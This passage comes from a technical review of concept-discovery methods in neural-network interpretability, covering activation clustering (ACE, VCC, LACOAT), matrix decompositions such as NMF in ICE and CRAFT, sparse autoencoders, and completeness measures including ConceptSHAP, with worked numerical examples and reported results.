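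An enlarged segment also looks unlike anything in the training data. Ghorbani and colleagues say in the main text that they resize segments without preserving their proportions, but in the appendix that they pad them with grey. Stretching distorts shapes, while padding surrounds a wheel or a patch of fur with a blank area that no ordinary photograph has. The activations may therefore partly reflect the stretching or padding. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that the method works best with classifiers that tolerate changes in scale and proportion.

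The choice of layer and the number of clusters also affect which concepts ACE finds. Segments are grouped by texture and colour in earlier layers and by object in later ones, so the researchers compared several layers and chose a compromise. They also tried an algorithm that sets the number of clusters itself, but it typically produced between 30 and 70, which they then had to merge. Even with 25 clusters, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny water as three concepts with similarly high scores. The network may treat them differently, or 25 clusters may have been too many, and ACE's output isn't enough to tell which.

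Because ACE examines one class at a time, it also can't find a concept that counts against the class and therefore never appears in its pictures. For example, if open water lowers the zebra score, ACE can't discover this from pictures of zebras on dry land. Nor can it find a relation such as "the ball is above the hoop", because every concept it finds is a patch of pixels.

### Linking concepts across layers

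In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis object that ACE cuts pictures by colour before searching for concepts in activations, so its segments may not match anything the network computes. They use activations for both steps. They first divide a picture into regions by grouping positions with similar activations at the highest layer they study. They then split each region using the activations of the next layer down, and repeat this down to the lowest layer. The regions therefore get smaller towards the early layers, as does the part of the picture that each unit responds to, whereas ACE's segments are the same size at every layer.

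They next cluster the regions at each layer much as ACE does, and like ACE, they feed each region to the network in isolation. This has the same problem of unnatural inputs, but they do it because the activations for a wheel in an intact picture may also contain information about the road around it.

The new part is a measure of how much an earlier concept contributes to a later one. Let v be the earlier concept's vector, q the centre of the later concept's cluster, and h(x) the later layer's activations for a region x. The strength of the link is

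(number of regions x for which a small step along v brings h(x) closer to q) / (number of regions x)

where x runs over the examples of the later concept. This is TCAV with closeness to a cluster in place of the class score, so it also counts only the direction of each effect. The concepts and links form a graph that runs from the early layers to the class. In the graph for "tow truck" in one network, "wheel" and "asphalt" feed into "wheel on the road".

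Kowal and colleagues studied every layer of three networks. The number of concepts per class peaked at around 20 about a third of the way through, then fell to about two at the end, typically the object and its background. Some of this decline may come from the procedure, which uses larger regions in later layers. To check that the concepts matter, Kowal and colleagues suppressed one randomly chosen concept at each of four layers. Accuracy fell faster than when they suppressed random directions, although random directions are a weak baseline, as with amnesic probing.

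They also used the graphs to examine why a network had classified a tricycle as a rickshaw. The wheel and handlebar resembled concepts from the tricycle graph. The background and the folding hood resembled rickshaw concepts from the second of four layers onwards, and Kowal and colleagues suggest that this may have caused the error. It is a good hypothesis, and removing the hood from the picture would test it. However, these graphs are slow to compute. One with four layers took 15 minutes on average, and one with all layers took 36 hours.

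### Clustering words in context

Text is already divided into words, so a language model needs no segmentation step. The researcher can run whole sentences through the model and cluster the activations of the individual words. Each word stays in its original sentence, which avoids ACE's unnatural inputs, but its activation then mixes the word with its context. *Rationalization through Concepts* (Antognini and Faltings, 2021) comes closer to cutting out pieces. Its system picks excerpts from a beer review that concern different aspects of the beer and predicts the rating from them. But the system is a new classifier that learns its concepts during training, so it can't be used to find what an existing classifier has learned.

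Dalvi and colleagues obtained their 1,000 BERT clusters with hierarchical clustering. Every word occurrence starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the spread within clusters. For clusters of sizes a and b whose centres lie a distance d apart, the added spread is

ab / (a + b) × d²

Merging two single words at d = 2 gives ½ × 4 = 2, while merging two clusters of ten words at the same distance gives 5 × 4 = 20, so small clusters tend to merge first. The sequence of mergers forms a tree, in which the clusters of percentages and sums of money mentioned earlier are siblings under "decimal numbers". Annotators found that 142 of 187 clusters still made sense after merging with their sibling. A single run of clustering therefore produces both broad and narrow candidates for probing.

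Some of the clusters probably wouldn't appear on anyone's list of grammatical categories. One contained "Moms", "Granny", "Maid" and "Nanny" along with "housekeeping" from a headline about welfare staff, although the headline didn't indicate anyone's gender. That suggests probing for gender associations in job words.

Memory limits what this method can discover. It compares every pair of activations, which takes about 400 GB for 200,000 word occurrences. Dalvi and colleagues started with about 5 million occurrences and kept about 210,000, leaving out grammatical words such as conjunctions, words that occurred once, and words that occurred more than ten times. They therefore could not have found a concept consisting of "but" and "although", even if BERT used it heavily.

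### From clusters to predictions

BERT's clusters were evidence only that the model encodes concepts, not that it uses them. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) connected clusters to single predictions with a method called LACOAT. It clusters the training data, uses gradients to find the words that mattered most for a new input, and assigns those words to the clusters they fit best. To test whether the clusters affect predictions, Yu and colleagues subtracted the average activations of the most relevant cluster from the activations RoBERTa uses to compute its answer. This changed 44% of sentiment predictions, 46% of toxicity predictions and 9% of predictions on MultiNLI. Subtracting random vectors of the same length changed less than 1%.

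These effects are large, but they are weaker evidence about specific concepts than they seem. The subtraction takes place in the last layer, where 95% of the sentiment classifier's clusters contained almost only positive or almost only negative sentences. Subtracting the average of a positive cluster therefore mostly removes "positive", and it would be surprising if the prediction didn't change. A changed prediction doesn't show whether the model reached "positive" through praise for the acting or through a director's name. Clusters from middle layers could be more informative about that, but they need a separate test.

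Two newer studies replace the subtraction with a projection that removes only the cluster's direction. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models (2025)* does so when it uses LACOAT as a baseline. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, use the projection to compare hierarchical clustering with K-means and with a method of their own. Theirs learns a "codebook" of about 400 vectors. An encoder transforms each activation and replaces it with the nearest codebook vector, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original activation from that vector. All words with the same codebook vector form a concept. On film reviews and a Qwen language model, the costs were these:

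| Method | Most word pieces processed | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical clustering | 200,000 (failed beyond that) | 3.5 hours for 100,000 | 229 GB |
| K-means | 500,000 | 7 minutes | 17.5 GB |
| Codebook | 500,000 | 9 minutes | 2.5 GB |

The choice of method made little difference for RoBERTa. On news topics, removing the assigned concept changed the model's confidence by 0.718 to 0.726 across all three methods, as one would expect if most directions in its last layer encode the label. For Llama 2 on film reviews, removing the codebook's concepts had more effect (0.060) than removing those from hierarchical clustering (0.041) or K-means (0.023), but all three effects are small. The best reason to use the newer methods is that they can process more text.

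### What remains in use

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 still cluster activations, including those of new kinds of model. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) applied K-means to the activations of code models. They argue that probes score well on code partly because its syntax is so regular, and that input attribution can highlight the symbol "<" without revealing whether the model treats it as a comparison or as part of a type. Clusters can separate these uses. After they trained one model to identify programming languages, the share of clusters whose members shared a prefix fell from 32.9% to 12.3%, which suggests that the model organised its activations less by spelling.

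Wulff, Lanza and colleagues (2026) returned to hierarchical clustering in *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, applying it to a model that controls robots. They prefer it to sparse autoencoders because it needs less data, although in the LACOAT experiments, clusters lost their coherence with fewer than 1,000 training examples.

Choosing the number of clusters remains a weak point. Dalvi and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues tried standard ways of choosing it automatically, found them unreliable, and set it by hand. Wulff and colleagues used a distance threshold instead, and got an average of 15,704 clusters per layer from 24,000 samples. Compressing the activations to 100 dimensions reduced the average to 26, and also weighting them by the model's attention reduced it to 7. The clusters were poorly separated in every case, with average silhouette scores between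 0.08 and 0.16, where 1 means perfect separation. These results make it hard to treat any one set of clusters as the definitive concepts in a layer. A cluster is a more credible candidate for a probe if it reappears under different settings.

All three of these recent studies use activations from intact inputs rather than ACE's isolated segments. They also use language models or vision-language models to name or judge the clusters, and where they test a concept's effect, they remove the concept instead of computing a TCAV score. Like ACE, they assume that each piece of input belongs to one group. That assumption fits poorly with some of the clusters Dalvi and colleagues found, such as proper nouns at the start of a sentence, which combine two properties. Clustering can give every common combination its own group, but it can't describe one activation as part "proper noun" and part "first word".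 This limitation also matters for Yu, Garg and colleagues' comparison of their codebook with a sparse autoencoder. Removing the codebook's concept changed the model's confidence more than removing the autoencoder's (0.444 against 0.338 on news topics), but they had represented each activation by only the autoencoder's strongest feature, and an autoencoder normally uses several.

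## How are concepts found by decomposing a model's activations?

Decomposition writes each activation as a sum of concept vectors, each multiplied by a score for how strongly that concept is present. A piece of input can therefore have several concepts, whereas clustering puts it in only one group.

### One equation, several constraints

The researcher runs n inputs, or pieces of inputs, through the first stage of the model and stacks their activations into a matrix Z, with one row per input. The decomposition is

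Z ≈ HU

where the k rows of U are concept vectors and each row of H contains one input's scores for the k concepts. A single activation z is therefore roughly s₁u₁ + s₂u₂ + … + sₖuₖ. Most methods look for the H and U that minimise the sum of squared differences between Z and HU.

This goal alone does not determine the concepts. If R is any invertible k × k matrix, then HU = (HR)(R⁻¹U), so infinitely many sets of concept vectors rebuild the activations equally well. Each method therefore adds a constraint, which strongly influences what kind of concept it finds. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, compare methods in this way:

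| Method | Constraint | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | Each input scores 1 on one concept and 0 on the rest | An input cannot combine concepts |
| PCA (principal component analysis) or SVD (singular value decomposition) | The concept vectors are at right angles to each other | The error is as small as it can be for a given k, but scores can be negative and few are zero |
| NMF (non-negative matrix factorisation) | No score and no entry of a concept vector is negative | Concepts can only add to each other, as the parts of an object do |
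| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | A small network computes the scores, and only a few of them are above zero | There can be many more concepts than units in the layer |

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) describes all four as concept autoencoders. An encoder E turns an activation into concept scores, and a decoder D rebuilds the activation from those scores. The decoders in the table all work in much the same way, by adding up concept vectors, but the encoders differ more. K-means finds the nearest centre, PCA projects the activation onto each direction, and NMF searches for the best non-negative scores for every new input.

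The decoder lets the researcher pass the rebuilt activation to the model's second stage and compare the result, g(D(E(h(x)))), with the original prediction, f(x). Kůr and colleagues also prove limits on how much the two can differ. An ordinary probe has no decoder, so it does not allow this comparison.

### A worked example

Suppose that a layer has three units and that the class score is a weighted sum of their activations with weights w = (1, −1, 0.5). NMF with two concepts finds u₁ = (1, 0, 1) and u₂ = (0, 1, 0) from these three inputs:

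| Input | Activations | Score on concept 1 | Score on concept 2 | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| B | (0, 3, 0) | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| C | (2, 3, 2) | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The two concepts rebuild every row exactly. For C, 2 × (1, 0, 1) + 3 × (0, 1, 0) = (2, 3, 2). No other pair of non-negative vectors does this, except the same two reordered or rescaled (one could double a vector and halve its scores).

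A concept's weight for the class is u·w, which is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for the first concept and −1 for the second. In C, the concepts contribute 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 3 × (−1) = −3, which add up to the class score of 0. C contains two relevant concepts that cancel out, so the score alone doesn't distinguish it from an input with nothing relevant in it.

The other constraints give different concepts for the same activations. K-means with two clusters puts B and C together, with their centre at (1, 3, 1), and leaves A on its own. It then rebuilds C as (1, 3, 1), which has a class score of −1.5 instead of 0. SVD rebuilds every activation exactly, but its directions are (0.47, 0.75, 0.47) and (0.53, −0.66, 0.53). Both directions mix the two concepts, and the second subtracts one from the other. A zebra is hard to picture as some amount of "stripes minus grass", which is one reason Fel, Boutin and colleagues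 prefer NMF.

NMF could separate the concepts here because A contains only the first concept and B contains only the second. If every input had been a multiple of C, NMF could have rebuilt them all from the single vector (2, 3, 2). Similarly, if every striped animal in the pictures stands on grass, NMF may return "stripes on grass" as one concept.

### ICE: from concepts to the class score

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability of CNN Models Using Non-Negative Concept Activation Vectors*, reworked ACE into a method that makes this calculation for real image classifiers. It became known as ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanation). ICE doesn't cut pictures into segments, because the late layers of a convolutional network already compute separate activations for different positions in the picture. In ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the last stage has 49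 positions with 2,048 activations each. Fifty pictures would therefore yield 2,450 rows for Z. The method then takes four steps:

1. Stack the activations from all positions in the pictures of one class.
2. Run NMF with a number of concepts that the user chooses.
3. For a new picture, compute the concept scores at every position. These form a map of where each concept appears.
4. Average each concept's scores over the positions and multiply the result by the concept's weight u·w.

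The last step works because the network averages over positions before it applies the class weights. Kůr and colleagues show that the contributions and the classifier's constant add up exactly to the class score of the rebuilt activations. This sum equals the original class score only if the rebuilding loses nothing that affects the score.

The weight u·w is also the directional derivative that TCAV uses, up to a factor of the vector's length. ICE keeps the derivative's size, which TCAV discards, and multiplies it by how much of the concept is present.

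This simplicity depends on the layer. NMF needs activations that are never negative. This is true after a ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, but not in every layer of every model. The exact sum also requires that only averaging and a weighted sum follow the layer.

### Extraction and importance

In the worked example, NMF never used the class weights. With weights of (1, 0, −1), it would have found the same two concepts and the decomposition would have been just as accurate, but both concepts would have had a weight of 0 and so no effect on the class score.

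Fel, Boutin and colleagues therefore separate concept extraction from concept importance. They give the example of grass in pictures of St Bernards, which may account for a good deal of the activations even if the network doesn't need it to recognise the dog. Extraction finds concepts that the model encodes. To find which of them the model relies on, a researcher has to bring in the second stage, and there are several ways to do this for a single input:

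- Insertion: start with all concept scores at zero, restore one, and measure the change in the output.
- Occlusion: start with all the scores, set one to zero, and measure the change.
- Gradient times input: multiply each score by the slope of the output with respect to that score.

If the output is a weighted sum of the concept scores, the three rules agree. Fel, Boutin and colleagues prove that in this case occlusion, gradient times input and two related methods also rank the concepts in the best possible order for removal. The contributions add up, so removing the concept with the largest contribution always lowers the class score the most.

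The rules can disagree at earlier layers, where the second stage is no longer linear. Suppose the output is the larger of two concept scores, and both are 1. Insertion gives each concept an importance of 1, because either one alone would produce the full output. Occlusion gives each an importance of 0, because removing one leaves the output at 1. Both results are correct, because insertion tests whether a concept is sufficient for the output and occlusion tests whether it is necessary.

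A concept's importance can also vary between pictures of the same class. For the class "lemon", Fel, Boutin and colleagues found that the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the pictures. The network was only 40% accurate on pictures in which the most important concept was a pile of round, yellow things. Peel texture also caused errors, for example when the network classified an orange as a lemon. Averaging importance over the class would hide the less common strategy and its poor accuracy.

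### CRAFT: smaller concepts and stronger tests

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) also uses NMF but first cuts each picture into rectangular crops. These are less unnatural than ACE's segments because training often includes crops. The method uses pictures that the network assigns to the class, correctly or not, because correctly classified pictures alone might not reveal the network's biases.

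They object that ICE treats grass at the bottom of a picture and grass at the top as different concepts. This seems mistaken if Kůr and colleagues describe ICE correctly. In their account, ICE uses the same concept vectors at every position, so two patches of grass with similar activations would score on the same concept.

CRAFT's first addition is a way to split concepts. Fel, Picard and colleagues argue that late layers merge the different features of a class, because the network has to separate the classes by the end. If a concept is hard to understand, they take the 10% of crops that score highest on it and run NMF again on those crops' activations from an earlier layer. They tested this with 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people, who picked the odd one out from five crops. The experts' accuracy was 70.2% for concepts and 74.8% for sub-concepts, a difference that could be chance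 (p = 0.18). The other participants' accuracy rose from 61.1% to 67.0% (p = 0.043). So splitting helps somewhat, but the original concepts were already fairly coherent.

The second addition is a measure of importance from sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertainty in a calculation's inputs affects its result. CRAFT multiplies each concept score by a random number between 0 and 1, runs the rest of the network, and repeats this many times. The total Sobol index of concept i is

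(average variance of the output when only concept i varies) / (variance of the output when all concepts vary)

For input C above, the output is 3m₁ − 3m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the random numbers. The two terms have the same variance, so each concept has a Sobol index of 0.5. TCAV would give them scores of 1 and 0, because the first always raises the class score and the second always lowers it. The Sobol index measures the size of an effect but not its direction, and a researcher needs to know both.

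Unlike a slope, the index also measures interactions between concepts. If the output is m₁ × m₂, the class needs both concepts, and each has an index of 4/7. The two indices add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction. When Fel, Picard and colleagues removed and added concepts in order of importance on more than 100,000 images, the class score changed faster with the Sobol ranking than with the TCAV ranking.

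The third addition shows where a concept lies in a picture. This is difficult because NMF has no formula for the scores that can be differentiated. But the best solution must satisfy certain equations, and the implicit function theorem uses them to give the rate at which the solution shifts when the activations change. CRAFT combines this rate with the network's ordinary gradients to produce a heatmap for each concept. In one example, ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. An ordinary heatmap showed only which area mattered, while CRAFT linked the astronaut's trousers to a concept of ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow, and the ground to a concept of dirt.

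Fel, Picard and colleagues also tested whether the explanations helped people predict a classifier's output on new pictures. The figures below are people's accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who had seen no explanations, so 1 means no benefit:

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Two kinds of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without its heatmaps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
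| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best ordinary heatmap | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

CRAFT helped people a lot on the huskies and wolves dataset, where the task was to spot a bias in the classifier. On the leaves dataset, it helped barely more than ordinary heatmaps. On the foxes dataset, where people had to understand complicated errors, they did worse with CRAFT than with no explanation. So concepts seem to help most when the classifier follows a fairly simple rule.

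### Directions ranked by their effect

CRAFT and ICE look for concepts first and then measure their importance. *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues, 2023) instead uses importance to choose which directions to examine. It starts with SVD, which normally ranks directions by singular value, a measure of how much of the activations lies along each one.

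The worked example shows that this ranking can mislead, because the direction that explains the most about the activations has almost no effect on the prediction. The first direction has a singular value of 5.1 and the second 2.9, but a step along the first changes the class score by only −0.04, compared with 1.46 for the second. For input A, the first direction contributes −0.08 to the class score and the second contributes 3.08.

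Graziani and colleagues instead multiply the activation along each direction by the gradient along it. They average the products over the pictures of one class and compare the result with the other classes:

importance = (average for the class − average for the other classes) / standard deviation for the other classes

Averaging each class separately matters because positive and negative effects can cancel. For example, the second direction contributes 3.08, −2.90 and 0.18 to inputs A, B and C, an average of only 0.12. Because each class is also compared with the others, a direction that has the same effect on every class ranks low.

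An important direction can still mix several concepts. In Inception-V3, one direction that ranked high for police vans responded to both vehicle parts and dogs' paws. Graziani and colleagues clustered the pictures with the highest values along each direction and used the average activation of each cluster as a new concept vector. This separated the lettering on the van from dog fur. The high rank was for the mixed direction, so each new vector needs its own test before one can conclude that the network relies on it.

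The last step also drops SVD's requirement that directions be at right angles to each other. This is probably better, because networks can represent more features than they have neurons, as Graziani and colleagues point out, and a layer with 1,000 units has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles.

### Concepts with more than one dimension

So far, each concept has had one direction and each activation one score along it. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, argue that this is too restrictive and let a concept be a plane or a larger subspace. In the worked example, the closest NMF's two concepts can get to an activation of (3, 3, 1) is (2, 3, 2), which gives a class score of 0 instead of the true 0.5. If the first concept were the plane of the first and third units, its part of the activation would be (3, 0, 1). It would then contribute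 3.5 to the class score and the second concept would contribute −3, which add up to the true score of 0.5.

To find such subspaces, MCD writes each activation as a combination of as few other activations as possible. Activations in the same subspace can reconstruct each other even if they are far apart, so MCD groups activations that help reconstruct one another. It then runs PCA on each group to find how many axes the group has and what they are. MCD splits a new activation into one part per concept and a residual that lies outside all the concepts. Multiplying each part by the class weights gives contributions that add up to the class score.

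This exact sum doesn't show that the subspaces were well chosen, because the residual counts as a concept and the contributions would also add up for subspaces chosen at random. The split also has to be unique, and the condition that Vielhaben and colleagues give, that no two subspaces overlap, doesn't guarantee it. For example, three different lines through the origin of a plane meet only at zero, but a point in the plane can be written as a sum of points on them in many ways. Uniqueness requires that no concept contain a direction that can be built from directions in the others.

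Vielhaben and colleagues report that MCD needs fewer concepts than one-directional methods to account for the same share of the model's prediction. But each of its concepts can contain several directions, so a lower count does not necessarily make the explanation simpler. If concepts do have several dimensions, a linear probe can miss differences that change the class score. For example, a probe with the direction (1, 0, 1) gives the same output for (3, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 3), although their class scores are 3.5 and 2.5. Researchers still represent concepts as subspaces. Kůr and colleagues cite a 2026 method by Dalili and Mahdavi that builds subspaces into sparse autoencoders.

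### How a sparse autoencoder works

ICE and CRAFT typically extract a small set of concepts for one class at a time. An SAE can have thousands of units and learn from all kinds of input together. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 16,384 units on DINOv3, an image model that learned from pictures without labels. DINOv3 divides a picture into patches and computes 1,024 activations for each patch. The encoder and decoder are

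s = ReLU(W(z − b) + c)

ẑ = sU + b

where z is the activation, s contains the scores of the SAE's units, and ẑ is the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts the matrices W and U and the constants b and c. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, which lets the encoder switch units off. The loss has one term for the error and one for the scores:

loss = ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ)

A larger λ gives fewer active units and usually a larger error. Without the second term, an SAE with more units than the layer has activations could rebuild those activations perfectly without finding anything meaningful. A variant called TopK drops this term and keeps only a fixed number of the highest scores, such as 64 out of 16,384.

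Even when few units are active, a single unit may stand for more than one concept. Suppose the concept vectors have length 1, so the SAE can't reduce the penalty by pairing small scores with long vectors. To rebuild input C, units for the two separate concepts need scores of 2.83 and 3, a total of 5.83. A single unit that points along (2, 3, 2) needs a score of only 4.12. Both options rebuild C exactly, but the single unit has the lower penalty. If stripes on grass are common, an SAE with spare units may therefore learn a unit for the combination.

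"Matryoshka" SAEs are designed to reduce such problems, especially the splitting of a general concept into many narrow ones. During training, the first m units must rebuild the activation by themselves, for several random values of m. This encourages the early units to represent general concepts and the later ones to represent details, without changing how the SAE works once trained.

### Reconstruction, sparsity and cost

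The older methods trade off a small error against few active concepts. Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared PCA, NMF and k-means on the last layer of ResNet-50 and concluded that NMF was the best compromise. PCA had a relative error of 0.54, NMF 0.57 and k-means 0.66. None of PCA's scores were zero, compared with 44% for NMF and 95% for k-means.

Beattie and colleagues compared newer SAEs with similar methods and checked whether the units matched concepts that people had labelled. They fitted every method to pictures from ImageNet and tested it on ADE20K, a collection of photographs with regions labelled as a person, a toilet and so on. In the table, always guessing the average activation would give an error of 1. A class counts as found if a single unit detects it with an average precision of at least 0.3, where 1 is perfect. SemiNMF is a version of NMF that allows negative numbers in the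 concept vectors but not in the scores.

| Method | Error on ImageNet | Active units per patch | Share of classes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.508 | 1 | 2.6% |
| PCA | 0.288 | 256 | 7.9% |
| SemiNMF | 0.298 | 256 | 7.9% |
| SAE | 0.166 | 379 | 26.4% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.591 | 6.5 | 40.5% |
| Matryoshka SAE with TopK | 0.207 | 64 | 57.6% |

Reconstruction error is a poor guide to how many concepts a method finds. The Matryoshka SAE without TopK reconstructed the activations less accurately than k-means but found about 15 times as many classes. On a different image model, an SAE with a low error of 0.120 found only 9.2% of the classes. Beattie and colleagues conclude that error and sparsity measure how well a method compresses activations, not how well its units match concepts. They cite a similar result for language models in SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues.

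The SAEs had one advantage over PCA in this comparison, because the test picks the best unit for each class and an SAE offers 16,384 candidates, while PCA offered 256. The number of candidates can't explain the poor result of k-means, which also had 16,384 clusters. Its clusters were purer than the plain SAE's units (0.795 against 0.748, measured on the 16 patches with the highest scores). But with so many clusters, each one probably covered only a small part of a class such as "person", while an SAE unit could respond to the whole class.

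SAEs still have trouble with rare concepts. On pictures of fish, Beattie and colleagues found units for about 70% of the labelled body parts, but the rarer parts were much harder to find. This makes sense because training minimises the average error, and a rare concept contributes little to it. An SAE may therefore miss a shortcut that a classifier uses only occasionally, just as ACE can discard one when it filters clusters.

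A large SAE also needs much more storage and computation. Its encoder and decoder have about 2 × 16,384 × 1,024 ≈ 34 million weights, while 256 PCA directions need about 262,000 numbers. Beattie and colleagues trained each SAE on 100 million patches and repeated the training with different learning rates and values of λ. By contrast, Kůr and colleagues fitted decompositions with up to 50 concepts, including small SAEs, to 12,500 pictures. They also found that, for the same error in the rebuilt activations, ResNet-50's class scores changed by about the same amount with every method they used.

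A researcher can use one large SAE for every class, whereas ICE and CRAFT need a new decomposition for each. An SAE also scores a new input with a single matrix multiplication, while NMF needs a search. For a question about one class, NMF is probably more practical if the activations are non-negative. An SAE makes more sense if the researcher has many questions about the same layer, but they then have to find the relevant units among thousands.

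### Selecting the units that a classifier uses

Beattie and colleagues used subspecies labels to narrow down the units. They studied pairs of butterfly subspecies from two species, *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene*, that have evolved to look almost the same. For each unit, they took its highest score in every picture and estimated the probability p that a random picture of one subspecies would score higher than one of the other. They measured selectivity as 2 × |p − 0.5|, so a unit that ranks the pictures correctly 90% of the time has a selectivity of 0.8. In all three pairs tested, the most selective unit matched a trait that biologists already use to tell the butterflies apart, such as the fringe of the hindwing. A co-author who specialises in these butterflies judged that between 60% and 100% of the top five units matched such a trait.

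This is a useful way to find differences between the butterflies, but it does not involve a classifier's output. A classifier could separate the subspecies by the position of a red patch and ignore the fringe, and the fringe unit would have the same selectivity. To find units that affect a given classifier, a researcher can train the SAE on one of the classifier's layers and add these steps:

1. For each input, multiply every unit's score s by the slope of the class score along the unit's concept vector u, which gives s(u·∇g).
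2. Average these contributions within each class and select the units with the largest positive and negative values.
3. Subtract s·u from the original activation for a selected unit, run the second stage, and measure how much the prediction changes.

The first step uses the gradient-times-input rule described above, and Kůr and colleagues show that it applies to SAEs as well as NMF. If the layer feeds directly into the class scores, the result is the unit's exact contribution to the rebuilt class score. At an earlier layer, the result is only an estimate, so the third step is needed to confirm it. Subtracting from the original activation rather than the rebuilt one also keeps the SAE's reconstruction error out of the measurement.

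The earlier experiment on deleting a language model's SAE features suggests that this selection is worthwhile. Deleting features chosen partly by their gradient had nearly twice the effect of deleting those chosen only for their similarity to a probe's direction. But if a selected unit represents stripes on grass, further tests are needed to determine whether the stripes or the grass matters.

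## How much of a model's behaviour does a set of concepts explain?

Ten concepts with high TCAV scores may still explain a model's predictions poorly. They may largely repeat each other, like the wavy, calm and shiny water concepts that ACE found. Or each may matter a little while the most important concept is missing from the list, as Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) note in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*. A researcher can't detect either problem from the importance score of a single concept, and so needs to measure completeness, which is how well the model's predictions can be recovered from the whole set of concept scores.

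### The completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, compute it as follows:

1. Divide each input into parts, such as patches of a picture or runs of ten words, and record each part's activations at one layer.
2. Score each part on each concept by how closely its activations point along the concept vector, and set scores below a threshold to zero.
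3. Train a recovery function r that turns the concept scores s(x) back into activations. They used a small network with 500 hidden units.
4. Pass the recovered activations through the model's own second stage, which stays frozen, and measure how often the prediction g(r(s(x))) is correct.

completeness = (best accuracy from the concept scores − chance) / (model's accuracy − chance)

Suppose a film-review classifier is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 50% of the time, and predictions made from the concept scores can be right 80% of the time. The completeness is then (80 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.75.

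"Correct" here means that the prediction matches the true label, not the model's original prediction. If the classifier and its recovered version are both 90% accurate, completeness is 1, but they could disagree on up to 20% of the reviews by making mistakes on different ones. A researcher who wants to explain the model's errors should therefore also check how often the two agree.

Yeh and colleagues illustrate the need for the score with a model whose output is 1 if an odd number of concepts is present. Each concept is present in half of the inputs, independently of the others. With two concepts, A and B, there are four equally common cases:

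| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0 |
| absent | present | 1 |
| present | absent | 1 |
| present | present | 0 |

Someone who knows about both concepts can always work out the output, so the completeness is 1. Someone who knows only about A can do no better than guess, because half of the time the output is 1, whether or not A is present. Leaving out B therefore lowers the completeness from 1 to 0. Likewise, with ten concepts, any nine of them have a completeness of 0.

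TCAV would miss both concepts. The output is A + B − 2AB, so its slope along A is 1 − 2B. Among the inputs with an output of 1, half contain only A and have a slope of +1, and half contain only B and have a slope of −1. The TCAV score for A is therefore 0.5, the same as for a meaningless concept.

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a reviewer called this case pathological because part of a set of concepts usually gives partial information. That seems right, but real models can combine concepts in a similar but milder way, as when "not" and "good" together mean something that neither means alone.

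### Searching for a complete set

PCA, NMF and sparse autoencoders look for concepts that rebuild the activations. Yeh and colleagues instead look for concepts that recover the predictions. They choose the concept vectors and the recovery function together, by gradient descent, to maximise

log-probability of the correct label + λ₁ × closeness − λ₂ × overlap

The log-probability is computed from the recovered activations, so raising it tends to raise completeness. Closeness is the average similarity between each concept vector and the input parts nearest to it, and it favours concepts with a tight group of examples that a person can inspect. Overlap is the average similarity between different concept vectors. The paper recommends making λ₁ and λ₂ as large as possible without losing much completeness, which usually means keeping completeness above 0.95.

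They tried this on a version of Inception-V3 that recognised 50 kinds of animal with 90% accuracy. They started with 70 concept vectors and dropped one from every pair that pointed in almost the same direction, which left 53. So the penalty on overlap did not prevent duplicates by itself. Completeness was much lower without the log-probability in the objective.

The search covers all classes at once, so it can find concepts that several classes share. One of the 53 concepts was grass, which mattered for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. ACE would have to find grass separately for each animal.

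### Dividing the credit among concepts

A concept's contribution to completeness depends on which other concepts are already on the list. Yeh and colleagues deal with this by using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Their version, ConceptSHAP, adds the concepts one at a time, records how much each one raises the completeness, and averages over every possible order. Written as a sum over the sets S of other concepts that could come before concept i, its share is

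sᵢ = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [η(S with i) − η(S)]

where m is the number of concepts and η is the completeness. The factor with the factorials is the fraction of orders in which exactly the concepts in S come before i.

Suppose that A alone has a completeness of 0.5, B alone has 0.3, and both together have 0.9:

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
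| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The shares add up to 0.9, the completeness of the pair. Simpler rules give different totals. The two concepts' separate scores add up to 0.8, and the losses from removing each concept from the pair add up to 1.0.

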